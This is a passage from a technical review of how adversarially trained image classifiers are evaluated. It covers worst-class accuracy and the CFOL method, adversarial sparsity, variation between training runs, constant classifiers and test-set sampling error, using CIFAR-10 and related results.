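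Similar classes would cause errors in any network, so they don't explain why adversarial training widens the gap. In Tian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap between the best and worst class was five times as large after adversarial training as after standard training. A small example shows how minimising average error can have this effect. Suppose each input is a single number. An easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier is a boundary between them, and an attacker can move any input by 1 towards it. The table compares the boundary that minimises average error without an attack with the one that minimises it under attack:

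| Training | Boundary | Clean error, easy class | Clean error, hard class | Error under attack, easy class | Error under attack, hard class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | −0.34 | 5% | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Adversarial | 0.24 | 1% | 19% | 11% | 35% |

With the standard boundary, both classes have the same error rate under attack. Adversarial training moves the boundary into the hard class. This lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23%, but raises the hard class's error both with and without an attack. A model can similarly raise its average certified radius by neglecting hard images.

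Zhao and colleagues make the related argument that giving hard and easy classes equal weight in training leaves the hard ones with more errors. They base this on earlier theory for linear classifiers.

### Training for the worst class

If optimizing average performance causes the network to neglect some classes, training can focus on the worst class instead. Pethick and colleagues do this with class focused online learning (CFOL). It draws half of the training images equally from all classes and the other half from a distribution that shifts towards the classes where the network currently makes the most errors. CFOL leaves the attack and the loss unchanged and adds negligible computation.

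| Dataset | Average, standard adversarial training | Average, CFOL | Worst class, standard adversarial training | Worst class, CFOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 50.1% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.2% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| STL-10 | 36.9% | 37.6% | 5.9% | 12.3% |

On CIFAR-10, CFOL raises accuracy in the worst class by 8.5 points but lowers average accuracy by 1.2 points. Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy rises from 12.6% to 20.7%, so the gain is not limited to PGD. The trade-off is much worse on CIFAR-100, where the network classifies almost 300 fewer of the 10,000 images correctly, while the worst class gains four correct classifications out of 100.

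Which method looks better can depend on the choice of score. With a larger CIFAR-10 network, CFOL averages 55.2% and scores 32.8% on its worst class, while a published TRADES network averages 56.9% and scores 28.1% on its worst class. An evaluator who reports only averages would choose TRADES.

Improving accuracy on one class can shift errors to a similar one. Tian and colleagues reduced the weight of the robustness term in TRADES from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone. Accuracy on cats under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, but accuracy on dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%. Across both classes, the model gave 15 fewer correct answers out of 2,000.

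Giving a class too much weight in training can also lower its accuracy. In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) started from a TRADES network with 46% average accuracy and 23% in its worst class, and varied that class's weight in the training loss. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 improved the worst-class accuracy by 23.1%, apparently in relative terms, and hardly changed the average. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered both. Equal weights for ten classes would be 0.1 each, so part of the gain came from correcting a starting weight that was too low.

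Li and Liu propose to score such methods by the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. For CFOL on CIFAR-10 this gives 36% − 2% = 34%. The score is undefined on CIFAR-100, because the worst class started at zero and a relative gain is divided by the starting accuracy. It would also count an increase from 1% to 2% as a gain of 100%. Reporting the worst-class and average accuracies themselves avoids these problems.

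Zhao and colleagues improved accuracy on the weakest classes with less loss of average accuracy by changing the labels. Networks often learn from soft labels, which give the true class a probability below 1 and divide the rest among the other classes. With a true-class probability of 0.8 for every class, their network scored 24.2% and 30.9% on its two weakest classes. Using 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones raised these scores to 30.2% and 39.1%, with the average almost unchanged at 52.4%. They reported the saved version of the network with the highest mean of average and worst-class accuracy, which favours a balanced result.

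Whether the worst class matters more than the average depends on the use. Pethick and colleagues give the example of a road-sign system that is 99% accurate but never recognises a stop sign, which is possible if there are 100 equally common signs. The average is a reasonable guide if attacks fall on classes in the same proportions as in the test set, but an attacker who can choose the class will choose the weakest.

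### How many perturbations succeed

Robust accuracy also hides differences between images in the same class. A robustness curve shows how the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error varies across these images, but two images with the same minimum size can still differ in how many perturbations of that size cause errors.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose a measure of this, which they call adversarial sparsity. For an ℓ∞ budget, they consider only perturbations that change every value by exactly ε, up or down. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are 2³⁰⁷² such perturbations. The calculation for one image goes as follows:

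1. Choose a random direction, up or down, for every value, and put the values in a random order.
2. Let the attacker reverse any of the directions among the first m values, and keep the rest fixed.
3. Find the smallest m that allows a successful attack, using PGD and a binary search.
4. Repeat from 100 random starting points and average the results.

Suppose an image has three values and the only harmful perturbation raises all three. If the random directions are down, up, up and the order starts with the first value, the attacker needs to control one value, so m is 1. If the directions are down, up, down and the order is second, first, third, the attacker needs to control all three. High sparsity means that harmful perturbations are rare.

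Olivier and Raj compute the measure only for images that the model fails to defend. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with robust networks labelled by their creators:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 88% | 0% | 57 |
| Undefended, with JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0% | 81 |
| Rade and Moosavi | 92.08% | 57.5% | 209 |
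| Huang and colleagues | 89.58% | 57.5% | 227 |
| Huang and colleagues, averaged weights | 89.17% | 57.5% | 230 |

The three robust networks have the same robust accuracy, but on the images where the attack succeeds, an attacker must control about 10% more values to defeat the last network than to defeat Rade and Moosavi's. All three accuracies are whole multiples of 1/240, so they probably come from 240 test images. Each could easily be off by three points, so the true accuracies may differ.

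If k harmful perturbations are scattered evenly among the 2ⁿ possible ones, sparsity is roughly n − log₂ k. A difference of 21 would then mean that one network has about two million times as many harmful perturbations as the other. This estimate is rough because real harmful perturbations cluster together and the bounds that Olivier and Raj prove for the formula are loose.

Sparsity is hard to compare between networks with different robust accuracies. A network with 47.2% robust accuracy had a sparsity of 277, while one with 65.8% had a sparsity of 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images with the fewest harmful perturbations, which removes them from the calculation and lowers the average sparsity.

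Sparsity can distinguish models that all have zero robust accuracy. JPEG compression raises sparsity from 57 to 81 while robust accuracy stays at zero, and Olivier and Raj conclude that the compression blocks some perturbations. They expect a defence that only masks its gradients to leave sparsity unchanged, but masking could also raise sparsity, because a failed search makes the smallest successful m look larger. They reduced this risk by attacking through a differentiable version of the compression.

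A white-box attacker needs only one harmful perturbation, so sparsity is a poor measure of the threat that robust accuracy describes. Sparsity matters more when the attacker controls only part of the image. Olivier and Raj themselves recommend keeping accuracy as the main score.

### Means that describe no run

Papers usually report a mean and a standard deviation over a few training runs, and for PGD training the deviation is often only a few tenths of a point. Single-step training can vary far more, because catastrophic overfitting may ruin some runs but not others.

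Teymourian and colleagues trained the single-step method ATAS at several budgets. At 8/255, it averaged 41.91% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.38. At 12/255, it averaged 12.08%, with a standard deviation of 9.60. If that is the mean of three runs, as in their main results, the runs could have scored 5.3%, 5.3% and 25.7%, or 0.3%, 12.1% and 23.8%. Any three scores that fit these figures include one of at least 23% and one of at most 6%, so the mean is a poor predictor of the next run's score.

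Their results for FGSM with a random start are even more telling. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for four architectures. The last column shows three runs that would produce the reported mean and deviation:

| Architecture | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreActResNet-18 | 42.48% | 0.23 | all three near 42.5% |
| SENet-18 | 27.49% | 19.44 | 41.2%, 41.2%, 0% |
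| ResNet-18 | 14.15% | 20.01 | 42.5%, 0%, 0% |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

For ResNet-18, these are the only three scores that fit, apart from rounding, because accuracy can't be negative. Each run scored either about 42% or zero, so the four means reflect how many runs collapsed rather than four levels of robustness. With so few runs, listing every score would take no more space than the mean and deviation, and would make this obvious.

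Worst-class accuracy varies more between runs than average accuracy does. Over three runs of CFOL on CIFAR-10, Pethick and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 50.1% with a deviation of 0.08 points, and a worst-class accuracy of 30.8% with a deviation of 5.15 points. Errors can move between similar classes from one run to the next without changing the total. A gain of 8.5 points in the worst class is therefore less certain than the same gain in the average, although similar gains on other datasets make it more credible.

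### Constant classifiers

Adversarial training can produce a classifier that predicts the same class for every image, so its accuracy doesn't change under attack. Teymourian and colleagues tried ten settings of AAER, a single-step method with three penalty weights, on the tissue images of PathMNIST. In six of the ten, the network's accuracy was 18.64% both on unaltered images and under PGD, because it always predicted the most common class, which makes up 18.64% of the test images.

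These constant classifiers look perfectly robust when measured by attack success rate, because PGD never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Robust accuracy alone doesn't identify them either, since a seventh setting with 74.86% clean accuracy scored 18.84% under PGD, only 0.2 points more than they did. Clean accuracy distinguishes them from that setting, as does accuracy by class, because a constant classifier scores 100% on one class and zero on all the others.

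A mean over runs can also hide constant classifiers. For AAER on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Teymourian and colleagues report 33.03% clean accuracy with a deviation of 32.56, and 23.13% under PGD with a deviation of 18.57. Both results fit two runs at 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier on ten equally sized classes, and one normal run with 79.1% clean accuracy and 49.4% under PGD. The reported AutoAttack accuracy is 43.96% with a deviation of 0.32, which can't be a mean over the same three runs. A reader who looked only at the AutoAttack column would see no sign of a problem.

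### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images a model might face, so its score would change somewhat with a different sample. If the true accuracy is p and the test has N images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true value. For an accuracy near 50%, where the error is largest, this gives:

| Test images | Example | Standard error | 95% range | Smallest clear gap between two models |
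| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10 test set | 0.5 points | ±1.0 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | One CIFAR-10 class, or a typical ImageNet sample | 1.6 points | ±3.1 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | One CIFAR-100 class | 5.0 points | ±9.8 | 13.9 points |

The last column applies when the reader knows only the two scores. The six CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues found to score within about three points of one another on 1,000 images could therefore rank differently on new images. The 0.06-point lead on RobustBench is far too small to interpret. Such gaps are real for the images tested, but they are weak evidence about any others.

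Two models can be compared more precisely using results for individual images if both were tested on the same ones. Only the images on which the models disagree affect the gap between their scores. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 images, and one is right on 55 of these and the other on 45. The gap is one point and its standard error is √100/1,000, also one point, so the lead could easily be chance. A split of 70 to 30 would give a gap of four points, which is clear evidence of a difference even though it is below the 4.4 in the table.

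The worst class's score needs careful interpretation because evaluators pick that class for scoring lowest. Suppose all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had a true robust accuracy of 28%. With 100 images per class, the lowest measured score would still average about 17%, and chance alone would explain the 11-point gap. The 0% that Pethick and colleagues found is far below that, so the weakness is real. The rise from 0% to 4% with CFOL is a difference of four images, too few to show an improvement in that class. Zhao and colleagues instead report the mean of the worst tenth of the classes, which on CIFAR-100 is based on 1,000 images.

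A larger test set doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In the experiments of Teymourian and colleagues, TRADES led PGD training by 0.35 points under AutoAttack on one 18-layer network, with deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs. On a closely related 18-layer network, PGD training led by 0.04 points, and neither lead is a good reason to prefer one method.

Testing on a subset of images saves computation but adds sampling error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its scores are about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, choosing 2,500 of the 10,000 images at random gives a standard error of 0.8 points, so the subset alone could explain the difference. But the paper also left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used fewer steps, which can only raise the scores. It tested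 every model on the same images with the same attacks, so its scores can be compared with one another, but comparisons with the RobustBench leaderboard are not accurate to within half a point.
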